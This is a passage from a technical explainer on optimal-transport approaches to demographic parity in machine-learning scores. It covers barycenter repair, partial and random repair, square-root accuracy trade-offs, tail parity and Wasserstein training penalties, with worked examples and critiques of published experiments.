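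A faster solver doesn't help if the sample is too small to represent the population. Suppose two groups have exactly the same distribution, spread evenly over a cube with sides of length 1, and a developer samples 1,000 people from each. No repair is necessary, but the two samples differ by chance, so the optimal pairing joins people who are some distance apart. This distance averages about 0.014 with one feature, at least 0.15 with five, and at least 0.41 with ten.

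This happens because 1,000 people are spread thinly in a space with many dimensions. A ball of radius $r$ around a person has a volume proportional to $r^d$, which is tiny for small $r$ and large $d$, so most people have no close neighbor in the other sample. With $d > 2$ features, the error therefore shrinks only like $n^{-1/d}$. Halving it takes 32 times as many people with five features and about 1,000 times as many with ten, but only four times as many with one.

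A joint repair of many features can thus make two samples match perfectly while distorting the features to remove differences that exist only by chance. It may also leave real differences among people outside the sample. These problems are often milder in actual data than in data that fill a cube evenly. In the census data, for example, most people have no capital gains or losses, so the points occupy only a small part of the five-dimensional space.

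### More than two groups

With three or more groups, one transport map no longer gives the barycenter. An exact method has to consider every way of picking one person from each group, because each combination could be moved to its own point. Four groups of 1,000 people have a trillion combinations. If the numbers of people, groups and features can all grow, the problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast in every case.

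Practical methods approximate the barycenter. *Towards Universal Wasserstein Barycenters through Flow Matching* describes one that starts with a guess, finds the transport map from the guess to each group, moves every point of the guess to the weighted average of its destinations, and repeats. Each round requires solving one transport problem per group, so the work grows in proportion to the number of groups.

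### People who weren't in the sample

A coupling covers only the people in the sample. To repair a new applicant's features, a developer could add that person to the sample and solve the problem again, but this is slow and could change everyone else's repaired features.

De-Diego, Gordaliza and López-Fidalgo (2025), in *A Proposal of Smooth Interpolation to Optimal Transport for Restoring Biased Data*, extend the map from the sample to the whole space. Their method uses a property called cyclical monotonicity: if people in an optimal plan passed their destinations around in a circle, the total squared distance could not fall. On a line this just means that no two paths cross. It guarantees that there are numbers $\psi_i$, one for each person in the sample, such that choosing the $i$ with the largest value of

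$$\langle x,\tilde x_i\rangle-\psi_i$$

sends every sampled person $x_i$ to their own repaired point $\tilde x_i$. Here $\langle x,\tilde x_i\rangle$ is the sum of the products of corresponding features. For a new applicant with features $x$, the rule picks one of the existing repaired points in the same way.

This first version of the map has jumps, so it can send two nearly identical applicants to different points. A second step smooths the map while still sending everyone in the sample to the right point. How much the map can be smoothed depends on the $\psi_i$. De-Diego and colleagues find the values that allow the most smoothing by turning the problem into a search for the cycle with the lowest average edge weight in a network.

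In a simulation with 200 people per group, recomputing the whole plan for one new person in each group took 4.6 seconds, compared with 0.016 seconds for the interpolation. For 40 new people in each group, the times were 7.4 and 0.17 seconds. These data had only one feature, so sorting would have been faster than either method. The timings mainly indicate how much time interpolation could save when sorting isn't possible.

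Fairness improved unevenly. De-Diego and colleagues returned to the German credit data and repaired the credit amount, with age as the sensitive attribute. The ratio, averaged over ten splits of the data, compares the approval rate of applicants aged 25 or under with that of older applicants.

| Model | Ratio: original | Ratio: first step only | Ratio: with smoothing | Accuracy: original | Accuracy: with smoothing |
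|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 72.1% | 72.4% |
| Decision tree | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 71.6% | 72.4% |
| Gradient boosting | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.93 | 75.7% | 73.7% |

Only gradient boosting improved much, and the decision tree became less fair with smoothing. The standard deviation between splits was typically about 0.1, which is unsurprising because a test set of 100 people includes only about 19 younger applicants. Only one feature was repaired, so the model could still use the others as proxies for age, and the experiment is weak evidence of how well the interpolation itself works.

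An organization may have a large archive but know the sensitive attribute of only a few people. Langbridge, Quinn and Shorten (2024), in *Optimal Transport for Fairness*, give the example of job applicants, a small number of whom volunteer their religion and gender identity in a survey. They call this small labelled sample the research data and use it to design a repair for the whole archive. Their method computes the transport plans on a reduced set of interpolated points instead of the individual records, which makes the plans smaller and lets them cover people outside the sample. They report that it effectively repaired large amounts of new data in simulations and on the census data.

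Applying the repair still requires a group label for every record in the archive. Langbridge and colleagues assume that these labels exist or that someone has already estimated them by standard methods. They also assume that the archive and the research data come from the same unchanging population. This assumption may fail when people choose whether to answer a survey.

Their goal is also weaker than demographic parity. They repair features separately for people with and without a college education, because they want to correct unequal treatment at the same level of education but not differences in education itself. This ensures demographic parity only if the groups are equally educated, although they describe it as sufficient. If 60 percent of one group and 30 percent of the other have degrees, an employer who can still identify graduates from the repaired features and hires only graduates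 will hire twice as large a share of the first group.

### Learning the map with a neural network

Another way to handle people who weren't in the training data is to train a neural network to repair their features. The flow-matching paper, from September 2026, proposes a network with two outputs. One estimates a smoothed coupling between each group and the barycenter, which the method uses to generate approximate barycenter points. The other gives a velocity for every position and time. Moving a person's original features along these velocities in small steps produces the repaired features.

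The paper compares this network with twelve other barycenter methods on four datasets, using each method to repair the features before fitting a logistic regression. The table gives some of the results for COMPAS and a US youth survey. In COMPAS, the positive outcome is not reoffending within two years, and the groups are Black and white defendants. In the survey, the positive outcome is an income of at least the median, and there are four groups by sex and race. The ratio is the rate of positive predictions in another group divided by the rate in the favored group. For the survey, it is averaged over the three other groups.

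| Method | COMPAS: accuracy | COMPAS: ratio | Survey: accuracy | Survey: ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 69.2% | 0.66 | 83.7% | 0.84 |
| Discrete solver (empirical) | 67.0% | 1.01 | 81.3% | 0.96 |
| Gradient flow (empirical) | 65.9% | 0.98 | 81.0% | 1.00 |
| Normalizing flow (neural) | 67.4% | 0.87 | 83.1% | 0.94 |
| Relaxed neural transport (neural) | 68.1% | 0.85 | 83.0% | 0.95 |
| Flow matching (neural) | 67.6% | 1.02 | 82.4% | 1.00 |

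Empirical solvers, which move the sample points directly, came close to equal rates but lost more accuracy than most neural solvers, which closed only part of the gap. This is probably because the neural solvers' maps didn't move the groups all the way to a common distribution, so the features still contained information about the group. On the census data, one neural solver widened the gap, lowering the ratio from 0.51 to 0.36.

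The flow-matching network was the best compromise in this comparison, with ratios near 1 and higher accuracy than the empirical solvers. On the census data it raised the ratio to 1.01 and reduced accuracy by 1.2 points. But that ratio had a standard deviation of 0.17 between runs, so the ratio for a single trained network could be far from 1. An average of three ratios can also hide unequal treatment, since 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 average to 1. The reported network was chosen from six variants for the best balance between fairness and accuracy, which probably makes the comparison somewhat too favorable to it.

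## Partial repair and the price of fairness

Full repair can cost a lot of accuracy. In the experiments of Chzhen and colleagues, it raised a random forest's squared error by between 14 and 65 percent. A lender that can't accept such a loss can move the scores only part of the way. Feldman and colleagues proposed the simplest version, geometric repair, which replaces a value $x$ in group $a$ with

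$$(1-\lambda)\,x+\lambda\,T_a(x).$$

Here $T_a(x)$ is the fully repaired value, and $\lambda$ is the amount of repair, from 0 (none) to 1 (full). The scores of people with equal rank in two groups end up $1-\lambda$ times as far apart as before, so every Wasserstein distance between the groups' scores is multiplied by the same factor.

For the eight applicants in two equally weighted groups, half repair ($\lambda=0.5$) gives these scores.

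| Place in group | A before | B before | A after | B after | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.175 | 0.125 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Second | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.350 | 0.250 | 0.2 | 0.10 |
| Third | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.525 | 0.375 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| Highest | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.750 | 0.650 | 0.2 | 0.10 |

$W_1$ falls from 0.2 to 0.1, but a lender with a threshold of 0.5 still approves two applicants from A and one from B, so the gap in approval rates stays at 25 percentage points. The gap closes only when the score of A's third applicant drops to 0.5, which takes two-thirds of the full repair.

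The improvement is at other thresholds. Before the repair, every threshold between 0.1 and 0.8 produced a gap, and some gaps were as large as 50 points. Afterwards, no gap exceeded 25 points, and the thresholds with a gap covered a total width of 0.4 instead of 0.7. This helps a lender that doesn't yet know its threshold, but not one that has already settled on 0.5.

Half repair also makes the group easier to guess. The two groups originally shared the scores 0.2 and 0.6, so their total variation distance was 0.5. After half repair they share no scores, so the distance is 1. Anyone who knows the eight new scores can tell which group each applicant belongs to.

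### Random repair

An example from del Barrio and colleagues shows that a group can stay perfectly guessable until the repair is almost complete. The values of one group spread evenly from $K$ to $K+1$, and those of the other from $-K-1$ to $-K$. People of equal rank start $2K+1$ apart, and geometric repair reduces this distance to $(1-\lambda)(2K+1)$. Each group's values still span an interval of length 1, so the intervals don't overlap until the distance drops below 1. The total variation is therefore

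$$\min\big(1,\ (1-\lambda)(2K+1)\big).$$

With $K=2$, everyone's group remains certain up to 80 percent repair. With $K=12$, it remains certain up to 96 percent.

The previous example shows only that geometric repair has no general guarantee for $\lambda$ below 1. Most real groups overlap much more than the groups in that example, and geometric repair works better when they do. If two groups' scores follow bell curves with equal spread and means one standard deviation apart, the total variation is 0.38, and half repair lowers it to 0.20.

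Del Barrio and colleagues propose random repair, in which each person gets the fully repaired value with probability $\lambda$ and otherwise keeps the original. This guarantees that the total variation distance between the groups' distributions is at most $1-\lambda$.

After this partial repair, the total variation distance between the groups' score distributions is exactly $1-\lambda$ times its original value. Each group's repaired distribution is a mixture of the common distribution, with weight $\lambda$, and the group's original distribution, with weight $1-\lambda$. The common part cancels in any comparison between groups, so every difference in probability, including the approval gap at every threshold, is multiplied by $1-\lambda$. With $\lambda=0.5$, the expected approval gap between groups A and B at threshold 0.5 falls from 25 to 12.5 points.

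Random repair changes scores more than geometric repair, as measured by mean squared change. Geometric repair moves everyone a fraction $\lambda$ of the way, which produces $\lambda^2$ of the full repair's mean squared change, while random repair moves a random fraction $\lambda$ of people all the way, which produces $\lambda$ of it. For the eight applicants, half repair gives a mean squared change of 0.0028 if geometric and 0.0056 if random. Random repair also treats identical applicants differently by chance, which a lender may find hard to explain.

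In their census experiment, del Barrio and colleagues also compared random and geometric repair. They looked for the amount of repair at which a 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio of women's to men's positive predictions reached 0.8.

| Model | Error without repair | Random: amount | Random: error | Geometric: amount | Geometric: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 20.6% | 0.30 | 20.7% | 0.55 | 21.4% |
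| Random forest | 16.8% | 0.50 | 19.3% | 0.50 | 20.8% |

Random repair had the lower error for both models. This doesn't contradict the calculation above, because these are classification errors, which depend on how many predictions change, not how far the features move. The criterion is lenient, since a confidence interval can reach 0.8 while the estimated ratio is below 0.8.

### The square-root trade-off

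For squared error, there is an exact formula for the accuracy that partial repair saves. It requires a measure of unfairness on the same scale as the error. If $\nu_a$ is the distribution of a predictor $g$'s scores in group $a$, define

$$U(g)=\min_{\nu}\sum_a p_a\,W_2^2(\nu_a,\nu),$$

the weighted sum of squared distances from the groups to their own barycenter. With two groups this is $p_1p_2W_2^2(\nu_1,\nu_2)$. By the optimality theorem, $U(f^*)$ is also the increase in squared error that full parity requires when one starts from the best predictor $f^*$.

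Evgenii Chzhen and Nicolas Schreuder published the formula in 2022, and Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression*, derive it again as a special case of their own results. If a predictor may keep at most a fraction $\rho$ of the original unfairness, the smallest possible increase in squared error is

$$(1-\sqrt{\rho})^2\;U(f^*).$$

Geometric repair achieves this by moving each score a fraction $1-\sqrt\rho$ of the way to its fully repaired value. This multiplies each gap by $\sqrt\rho$, and therefore each squared gap by $\rho$. The squared change in each score is $(1-\sqrt\rho)^2$ times that of the full repair.

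The triangle inequality shows that no other predictor does better. We can treat a predictor's score distributions across the groups as a single point, and define the distance between two such points as the square root of the weighted sum of the groups' squared $W_2$ distances. Every point at which all groups have the same distribution is at least $\sqrt{U(f^*)}$ away from $f^*$. Any predictor $g$ that meets the limit is at most $\sqrt{\rho\,U(f^*)}$ away from one of these points. The distance from $f^*$ to $g$ must therefore be at least $(1-\sqrt\rho)\sqrt{U(f^*)}$, and squaring this bound gives the formula.

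| Unfairness removed | Fraction of the way moved | Share of the full price |
|---|---|---|
| 19% | 10% | 1% |
| 50% | 29% | 9% |
| 75% | 50% | 25% |
| 90% | 68% | 47% |
| 99% | 90% | 81% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

The first steps of the repair add almost no error, because $f^*$ has the lowest possible error and small changes near a minimum have little effect. Removing the last quarter of the unfairness accounts for three-quarters of the total increase in error.

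If the eight applicants' original scores are true probabilities, half repair raises the squared error from 0.1875 to 0.1903, and full repair raises it to 0.1988.

The table overstates the benefit of partial repair because it measures unfairness in squared distances. Removing 75 percent of the unfairness only halves the $W_2$ distance between the groups. It may also leave the approval gap at the lender's threshold unchanged, as in the example of the eight applicants.

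Wang and colleagues ran simulations that agree closely with the formula. They simulated 2,000 people in two groups, trained random forests on 40 percent of them, and halved the permitted $W_2$ distance. In new data, the distance fell by almost half, at about a quarter of the cost of full parity. In a separate simulation with three groups of different sizes, halving the largest distance also came at about a quarter of the full cost.

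However, partial repair doesn't move every group's scores by the same amount. In the three-group simulation, the smallest group made up 20 percent of the population and the largest 50 percent. When repair had halved the original distance, the smallest group's scores had moved almost three times as far as the largest group's. As in full repair, the weights cause much of this difference, because moving many people's scores adds more to the total error than moving a few people's.

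### Limits on $W_1$, $W_2$ and $W_\infty$

A developer can also set an absolute limit, $W_p\le\varepsilon$, on the distance between the groups' final scores, whereas Chzhen and Schreuder's limit is relative to the original unfairness. A model that already meets the absolute limit needs no repair. For two groups and squared error, Wang and colleagues found the most accurate solution under three versions of the absolute limit.

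They describe the scores at each rank by two numbers, the weighted average $\bar Q$ and the gap $\Delta=Q_1-Q_2$. Marking the original values with an asterisk, the squared change in scores splits into two parts:

$$p_1(Q_1^*-Q_1)^2+p_2(Q_2^*-Q_2)^2=(\bar Q^*-\bar Q)^2+p_1p_2(\Delta^*-\Delta)^2.$$

Changing the average adds error without making the groups any more similar, so the best solution keeps the average fixed and changes only the gaps between the groups. The new scores are $\bar Q^*+p_2\Delta$ in group 1 and $\bar Q^*-p_1\Delta$ in group 2.

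Under a $W_2$ limit, the best solution multiplies every gap by the same factor, which is geometric repair again. Under a $W_1$ limit, it subtracts the same constant from the size of every gap and sets gaps smaller than the constant to zero. Under a $W_\infty$ limit, it caps the size of every gap at $\varepsilon$. All three solutions preserve the order of scores within each group.

The differences come from how much each gap contributes to the distance. For $W_1$, shrinking any gap by 0.01 reduces the distance equally. Each further reduction of a gap adds more to the squared cost, so removing the same amount everywhere keeps the total lowest. For $W_2$, shrinking a large gap reduces the distance more than shrinking a small one by the same amount, so large gaps shrink more. For $W_\infty$, only the largest gaps affect the distance.

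The next table halves each distance for the eight applicants.

| Place in group | Original gap | $W_1\le0.1$ | $W_2\le0.106$ | $W_\infty\le0.15$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.1 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Second | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Third | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Highest | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Share of the full price | | 22% | 25% | 15% |

The prices of fairness aren't directly comparable, because halving one distance doesn't improve fairness by the same amount as halving another. At a threshold of 0.5, the lender still approves two applicants from A and one from B under all three limits.

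The choice between $W_1$ and $W_\infty$ matters more when the gap is concentrated in one part of the range. Wang and colleagues simulated two groups with an extra difference among the highest scores. Capping $W_\infty$ at half its original value left about 62 percent of ranks unchanged. A developer who worries mainly about a few very large gaps would therefore choose $W_\infty$, while one who wants exact equality wherever the groups are already close would choose $W_1$.

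### Income predictions in California

Wang and colleagues then predicted the logarithm of personal income for 207,019 working adults in California, using 2018 census survey data. The nine inputs included age, education, occupation and weekly hours. They used race only to define the groups, not as an input. They trained a gradient-boosting model on 40 percent of the data, fitted the repair on 30 percent and tested it on the rest.

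The original model explained 58 percent of the variance ($R^2 = 0.5817$). The average gap between white and non-white adults at equal ranks was 0.187 on the logarithmic scale, or about 20 percent in predicted income.

Fitting the repair for exact parity reduced the gap in the test data by more than 90 percent and lowered $R^2$ by only 0.0078. Relaxing the limit to about half the original distance recovered about 61 percent of the lost $R^2$. The $W_1$ and $W_2$ limits gave nearly identical results.

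By the square-root formula, the half-way limit should have recovered about 73 percent. Part of the shortfall is unrelated to fairness, since $R^2$ was still 0.0008 below the original model's when the limit was so loose that it hardly changed the scores. This is probably because converting each score to an estimated rank and back adds some error. Subtracting 0.0008 from both losses puts the half-way limit's recovery at about 69 percent.

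The team also compared white, Black and Asian adults. The largest gap was between Black and Asian adults under every limit, although white adults made up about three-quarters of the sample. An audit that compared each group only with white adults would have missed it. Aiming for exact parity reduced this gap from 0.279 to 0.082 in the test data and lowered $R^2$ by 0.0099. A repair that is exact in the sample used to fit it can therefore leave a noticeable gap among new people, so a developer should check that the limit holds on data not used for fitting.

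### Wasserstein and total variation penalties

Instead of setting a limit, a developer can add a penalty for unfairness to the squared error and minimize the sum. Generali Lince and colleagues worked out the best predictor for two groups under two such penalties, both when the model knows the group and when it doesn't. If it does, a penalty of $\kappa\,W_2^2$ leads back to geometric repair, with

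$$\lambda=\frac{\kappa}{\kappa+p_1p_2}.$$

Everyone moves the same fraction of the way. For two equally large groups, $\kappa=0.25$ gives half repair.

A penalty of $\kappa$ times the total variation has a very different effect. Bringing two people's scores closer together doesn't lower the total variation unless the scores become identical. The solution therefore pairs members of the two groups and either merges a pair completely or leaves both people alone. A pair with scores $h_1$ and $h_2$ merges at the weighted average $p_1h_1+p_2h_2$ if

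$$p_1p_2(h_1-h_2)^2\le\kappa.$$

The pairing minimizes the average of $\min\big(\kappa,\ p_1p_2(h_1-h_2)^2\big)$. Each pair contributes at most $\kappa$, so moving an unmerged pair further apart doesn't change the average, and the best pairing may not match equal ranks.

With $\kappa=0.01$, two of the eight applicants can merge only if their scores are at most 0.2 apart. The two applicants at 0.2, one from each group, pair without changing their scores, as do the two at 0.6. A's applicant at 0.4 and B's at 0.3 merge at 0.35. A's best applicant, at 0.8, and B's worst, at 0.1, keep their scores.

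| Repair | Mean squared change | $W_1$ | Total variation | Gap at threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.200 | 0.50 | 25 points |
| Geometric, half | 0.0028 | 0.100 | 1.00 | 25 points |
| Random, half | 0.0056 | 0.100 | 0.25 | 12.5 points |
| Total variation penalty | 0.0006 | 0.175 | 0.25 | 25 points |
| Full | 0.0113 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The penalty reaches the same total variation as random repair at a ninth of the cost, because it merges the lowest-cost pairs instead of choosing people at random. But it barely reduces $W_1$, because the scores of the people with the largest differences don't change.

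Generali Lince and colleagues connect the two penalties with two views of justice. They call the Wasserstein penalty egalitarian because the whole population shares the adjustment. They call the total variation penalty sufficientarian because it secures full equality for as many people as is feasible. Sufficientarianism is the view that what matters is whether people have enough. The second label fits less well because sufficientarians usually give priority to people who have too little, whereas this penalty helps those whose equality is easiest to achieve. In the example, the applicant with the lowest score receives no help.

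The total variation penalty can also treat two members of the same group very differently when their scores are almost equal, if one merges with a partner and the other doesn't. On law school and crime data, models with this penalty had a worse balance of accuracy and fairness than models with the Wasserstein penalty, even when fairness was measured by total variation. One likely reason is that small errors in the estimated scores are enough to separate a merged pair.

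### Parity only among high scores

Some decisions depend only on the top of the score distribution. A hospital may reserve intensive monitoring for patients at high predicted risk, and a housing agency may have homes only for the applicants it ranks highest. In *Demographic Parity Tails for Regression*, Le Nhat, Denis and Hebiri (2026) therefore require parity only at or above a chosen threshold $\tau$. The groups' distribution functions must agree at every score in that range, which makes approval rates equal for any cutoff there.

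In the first version of their method, the developer also chooses the share $u_0$ of each group that will score at most $\tau$. The most accurate solution for squared error then depends on a person's rank $u$ within their group. The new score is

$$\min\{\tau,\,Q_a(u)\}\ \text{ if } u\le u_0,\qquad \max\Big\{\tau,\ \sum_b p_b\,Q_b(u)\Big\}\ \text{ if } u>u_0.$$

People at the lower ranks keep their scores, capped at $\tau$. People at the higher ranks get the fully repaired score or $\tau$, whichever is higher.

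Suppose the lender with eight applicants wants parity above 0.5 and sets $u_0$ to three-quarters. The top applicant in each group gets 0.7, A's third applicant drops from 0.6 to 0.5, and everyone else keeps their score. The lender then approves one applicant from each group at 0.5, and approval rates are also equal at every higher threshold. The mean squared change in scores is 0.00375, a third of the change under full repair. Half geometric repair has a smaller mean squared change, 0.0028, but leaves the 25-point gap in approval rates at 0.5.

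If the lender required half of each group to score above 0.5, the method would have to lift the third applicants, whose fully repaired score is only 0.45, to just above 0.5. No best solution exists in such cases, because a slightly smaller lift would always change the scores less. Le Nhat and colleagues therefore add a fixed amount, 0.00001 in their experiments, which makes almost no difference to the error. The mean squared change for the eight applicants would be 0.00875, more than twice as much as before. In a second version of the method, an algorithm searches for the share $u_0$ with the lowest error, which in this example would be three-quarters.

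As with full repair, the repair step does not use outcomes, and for any model and data distribution, the largest gap at thresholds of $\tau$ or higher is on average at most a constant divided by the square root of the smallest group's expected sample size.

Le Nhat and colleagues tested the second version with random forests on three datasets, averaging over 20 random splits. They predicted law students' grades, crime rates in US communities, and house values in northern and southern California. As they lowered $\tau$, so that parity covered more of the range, the squared error rose and the largest gap at any threshold fell. Both measures moved from their values for the unrepaired forest to their values under full repair.

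The benefit of partial repair depends on the lender never using a threshold below $\tau$. If the lender with eight applicants later lowered its threshold to 0.35, it would approve three applicants from A and one from B, just as it would have without repair. Wang and colleagues mention a related 2026 method by Charpentier and colleagues, which enforces parity only at selected quantiles or thresholds. Such methods suit an organization that controls both the score and its use, but not one that sells scores to others.

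## Adding a Wasserstein penalty during training

A developer who controls a model's training can add the distance between the groups to the quantity that training minimizes. With two groups, the objective becomes

$$L(\theta)+\kappa\,W_1(\mu_1^\theta,\mu_2^\theta),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $L$ is the prediction loss, $\mu_a^\theta$ is the distribution of the model's scores in group $a$, and $\kappa$ is the weight of the penalty. With more groups, the developer can add up the distances between all pairs, or the distance from each group to the barycenter $\nu$. Jiang and colleagues do the latter for logistic regression, minimizing

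$$\alpha L(\theta)+(1-\alpha)\,\beta\sum_a W_1(\mu_a^\theta,\nu).$$

The effect of a given weight depends on which distance is penalized. Suppose a model could give each person any score, and the loss is squared error. As Generali Lince and colleagues showed, a penalty of $\kappa W_2^2$ then shrinks every gap by the same fraction, $\kappa/(\kappa+p_1p_2)$, so it never reaches parity. A penalty of $\kappa W_1$ subtracts $\kappa/(2p_1p_2)$ from every gap, the same kind of solution that Wang and colleagues found for a $W_1$ limit. For the eight applicants in two equally weighted groups, the largest gap is 0.3, so a $W_1$ penalty with $\kappa=0.15$ closes every gap. The same weight on $W_2^2$ closes 37.5 percent of each gap.

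Real models have less freedom. A logistic regression can't move one applicant's score without moving others, so training has to search for a compromise.

### One gradient step

Jiang and colleagues start from an ordinary logistic regression and repeat the following steps.

1. Compute everyone's score, $s=1/(1+e^{-\theta\cdot w})$, where $w$ lists the person's features, their group and a constant 1.
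2. Sort the scores within each group, and sort the points of the barycenter.
3. Match equal ranks, splitting a person between neighboring points where the numbers differ.
4. Work out which change in $\theta$ would bring the matched scores closer together.
5. Add the gradient of the prediction loss, with the chosen weights, and take a small step downhill.

In step 4, the gradient of the penalty for one group is

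$$\sum_{i,j}\gamma_{ij}\,\operatorname{sign}(s_i-\bar s_j)\,s_i(1-s_i)\,w_i,$$

where $\gamma_{ij}$ is the mass that links person $i$ to the barycenter point $\bar s_j$. The factor $s_i(1-s_i)$ is the slope of the logistic function, so scores near 0 or 1 barely respond. The formula treats the matching as fixed, which is legitimate because the matching depends only on the order of the scores, and a tiny change in $\theta$ doesn't alter that order.

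With the barycenter halfway between the two groups of the eight applicants, everyone in group A is above their partner and everyone in group B is below. To keep the example small, training changes only the intercept and the coefficient on membership in A. The gradient is 0.2 for the coefficient and 0.025 for the intercept. Subtracting these amounts lowers A's scores from 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 to about 0.17, 0.35, 0.54 and 0.76. B's scores also fall, by less than 0.01 each, because both groups share the intercept, even though raising B's scores would reduce the penalty. The distance between the groups drops from 0.20 to 0.16.

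The $W_1$ penalty gives two matched scores the same size gradient whether they are 0.01 or 0.3 apart, so with a fixed step size the scores can overshoot and oscillate. The $W_2^2$ gradient is proportional to the gap, so it shrinks as the scores get closer.

The prediction loss contributes almost nothing to the first step because the starting model already minimizes it. It pulls the scores back more strongly as they move away from their original values.

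Sorting makes these computations fast. Jiang and colleagues report about 0.02 seconds per step on the full training data. They computed the barycenter only once, from the starting model's scores, so the target stayed fixed while the groups' scores moved towards it.

### Why the distance gives a usable gradient

Jiang and colleagues chose the Wasserstein distance because it shrinks steadily as two samples of scores approach each other. Penalizing the gap in approval rates at the lender's threshold might seem more direct, but the gradient of that gap is zero almost everywhere, because a slight change in the scores usually changes nobody's decision. Total variation has a similar defect, because it usually stays close to 1 as two samples of finely graded scores approach each other.

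Another solution is to blur each score into a small bump and compare the resulting smooth curves. *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025) does this with a different measure of the distance between two distributions. On four tabular datasets and one image dataset, it improved demographic parity while keeping accuracy competitive, and its results were less sensitive to the penalty's weight than those of earlier penalties.

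The loss of a logistic regression is convex, so gradient descent can reach its minimum from any starting point. Adding the Wasserstein penalty removes this guarantee. The penalty isn't convex in the parameters, because the logistic function flattens out at both ends and the matching changes whenever two scores swap places. The result can therefore depend on where training starts and when it stops. Jiang and colleagues suggest stopping early to control the trade-off between disparity and error. In their example, which used a bank's customer data, disparity generally fell and error rose as training continued.

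### Small batches

Neural networks usually train on batches of a few dozen examples, and the distance between two small samples overstates the distance between the groups they come from. If both groups' scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the true distance is zero, but two samples of $n$ people each are about $0.44/\sqrt n$ apart on average.

| People per group in the batch | Average $W_1$ when the true distance is 0 |
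|---|---|
| 16 | 0.11 |
| 50 | 0.06 |
| 500 | 0.02 |

Averaging over many batches doesn't remove this error, because it always has the same sign. The error also distorts training. It is proportional to the spread of the scores, so the model can reduce it by squeezing everyone's scores together, which makes them less informative without making the groups more equal.

The problem is worse when a group is small. If a group makes up 5 percent of the data, a random batch of 32 contains one or two of its members on average, and about one batch in five contains none. Drawing a fixed number of people from each group ensures that every batch includes all groups, but it does not remove the bias.

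*Metrizing Fairness* (2022) tested how much biased gradients matter, with batches of about 4 and 50 examples. Even a slight bias hurt training unless the batches were large, while methods with unbiased gradients quickly found good solutions with small ones. The unbiased method replaces $W_1$ with the energy distance,

$$2\,\mathbb{E}|X-Y|-\mathbb{E}|X-X'|-\mathbb{E}|Y-Y'|,$$

where $X$ and $X'$ are the scores of two random members of one group, and $Y$ and $Y'$ those of two members of the other. Each term is an average over pairs, and the average over pairs of different people in a batch is an unbiased estimate of it. For scores on a line, the energy distance equals $2\int(F_a-F_b)^2\,dt$. It therefore adds up squared gaps in approval rates where $W_1$ adds up absolute ones, and is likewise zero only when the distributions are equal.

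*Tackling Algorithmic Bias in Neural-Network Classifiers using Wasserstein-2 Regularization* (2019) keeps the Wasserstein distance. Its algorithm estimates each group's score distribution in advance and computes gradients batch by batch, so a person's rank doesn't depend on who else is in the batch. The stored distributions go out of date as the model changes, so they need refreshing.

### The first experiments

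Jiang and colleagues tested their penalty on four datasets:

- **Adult:** 48,842 people in the US census, in four groups by race and sex.
- **German credit:** 1,000 borrowers in two age groups.
- **Bank marketing:** 41,188 customers in five age groups.
- **Communities and Crime:** 1,994 US communities in eight groups by racial composition.

Each cell below gives the error rate at a threshold of 0.5, followed by the summed disparity. The summed disparity adds up the $W_1$ distances between all pairs of groups, so it tends to be larger when there are more groups.

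| Method | Adult | German credit | Bank marketing | Crime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 14.2% / 0.806 | 24.8% / 0.103 | 9.4% / 0.610 | 11.6% / 7.649 |
| Shifting each group's scores | 16.5% / 1.058 | 24.8% / 0.045 | 9.7% / 1.057 | 32.1% / 2.679 |
| Constraint at one threshold | 20.5% / 0.166 | 31.8% / 0.149 | 10.5% / 0.076 | 28.9% / 2.003 |
| Constraints at 21 thresholds | 21.9% / 0.203 | 30.6% / 0.021 | 10.5% / 0.184 | 30.3% / 1.628 |
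| $W_1$ penalty | 19.9% / 0.044 | 30.6% / 0.003 | 11.4% / 0.050 | 31.3% / 0.039 |
| $W_1$ penalty, group not an input | 23.0% / 0.023 | 30.6% / 0.010 | 11.4% / 0.018 | 31.3% / 0.051 |
| $W_1$ post-processing | 17.4% / 0.042 | 25.8% / 0.023 | 10.0% / 0.062 | 32.1% / 0.680 |

The paper abbreviates the method with 21 thresholds as "Adv. Constr. Opt.", but it is constrained optimization with extra constraints, not adversarial training.

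On Adult, post-processing removed as much disparity as the penalty and made fewer errors. On the crime data, the penalty left far less disparity. The average distance across the 28 pairs of groups was 0.001 with the penalty and 0.024 with post-processing. Post-processing had to estimate eight distributions from only 1,495 training communities, which probably explains part of the difference.

However, the penalty may have achieved this by making the model nearly useless. The task was to predict which communities had crime rates above the 70th percentile, so predicting low crime everywhere would be wrong about 30 percent of the time. At a threshold of 0.5, the penalized model was wrong 31.3 percent of the time and had no gap between the eight groups. Its average error over 100 thresholds was almost the same, 31.5 percent. This is what one would expect if nearly every community got a very low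 score. The German and bank results look similar. About 30 percent of the German borrowers are bad risks and about 11 percent of the bank's customers subscribed, and the penalized models' error rates nearly match these figures. The penalized model clearly beat a constant prediction only on Adult, where about 24 percent of people have high incomes, and only when group membership was an input.

The team chose the settings with the lowest summed disparity, which favors such models because a constant score has no disparity. Some of the settings it tried had $\alpha=0$, which removes the prediction loss. The comparison with the constrained methods is also uneven, because those methods trained for 50 steps with some permitted slack, while the penalty method trained for up to 80,000. A better test would compare disparities at the same error. Based on these results, a lender that is allowed to use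 group membership when it scores applicants has little reason to prefer the penalty to post-processing.

Jiang and colleagues also prove that a small penalty in a large sample implies a small distance in the population. For two groups, guaranteeing an error of at most 0.05 with 95 percent confidence takes about 112,000 people in each group. The proof also assumes a fixed model, but in practice the model is trained to make the distance small in that same sample. The developer should therefore check the gap on new data, as with a fitted repair.

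### The cost of reaching the nearest fair scores

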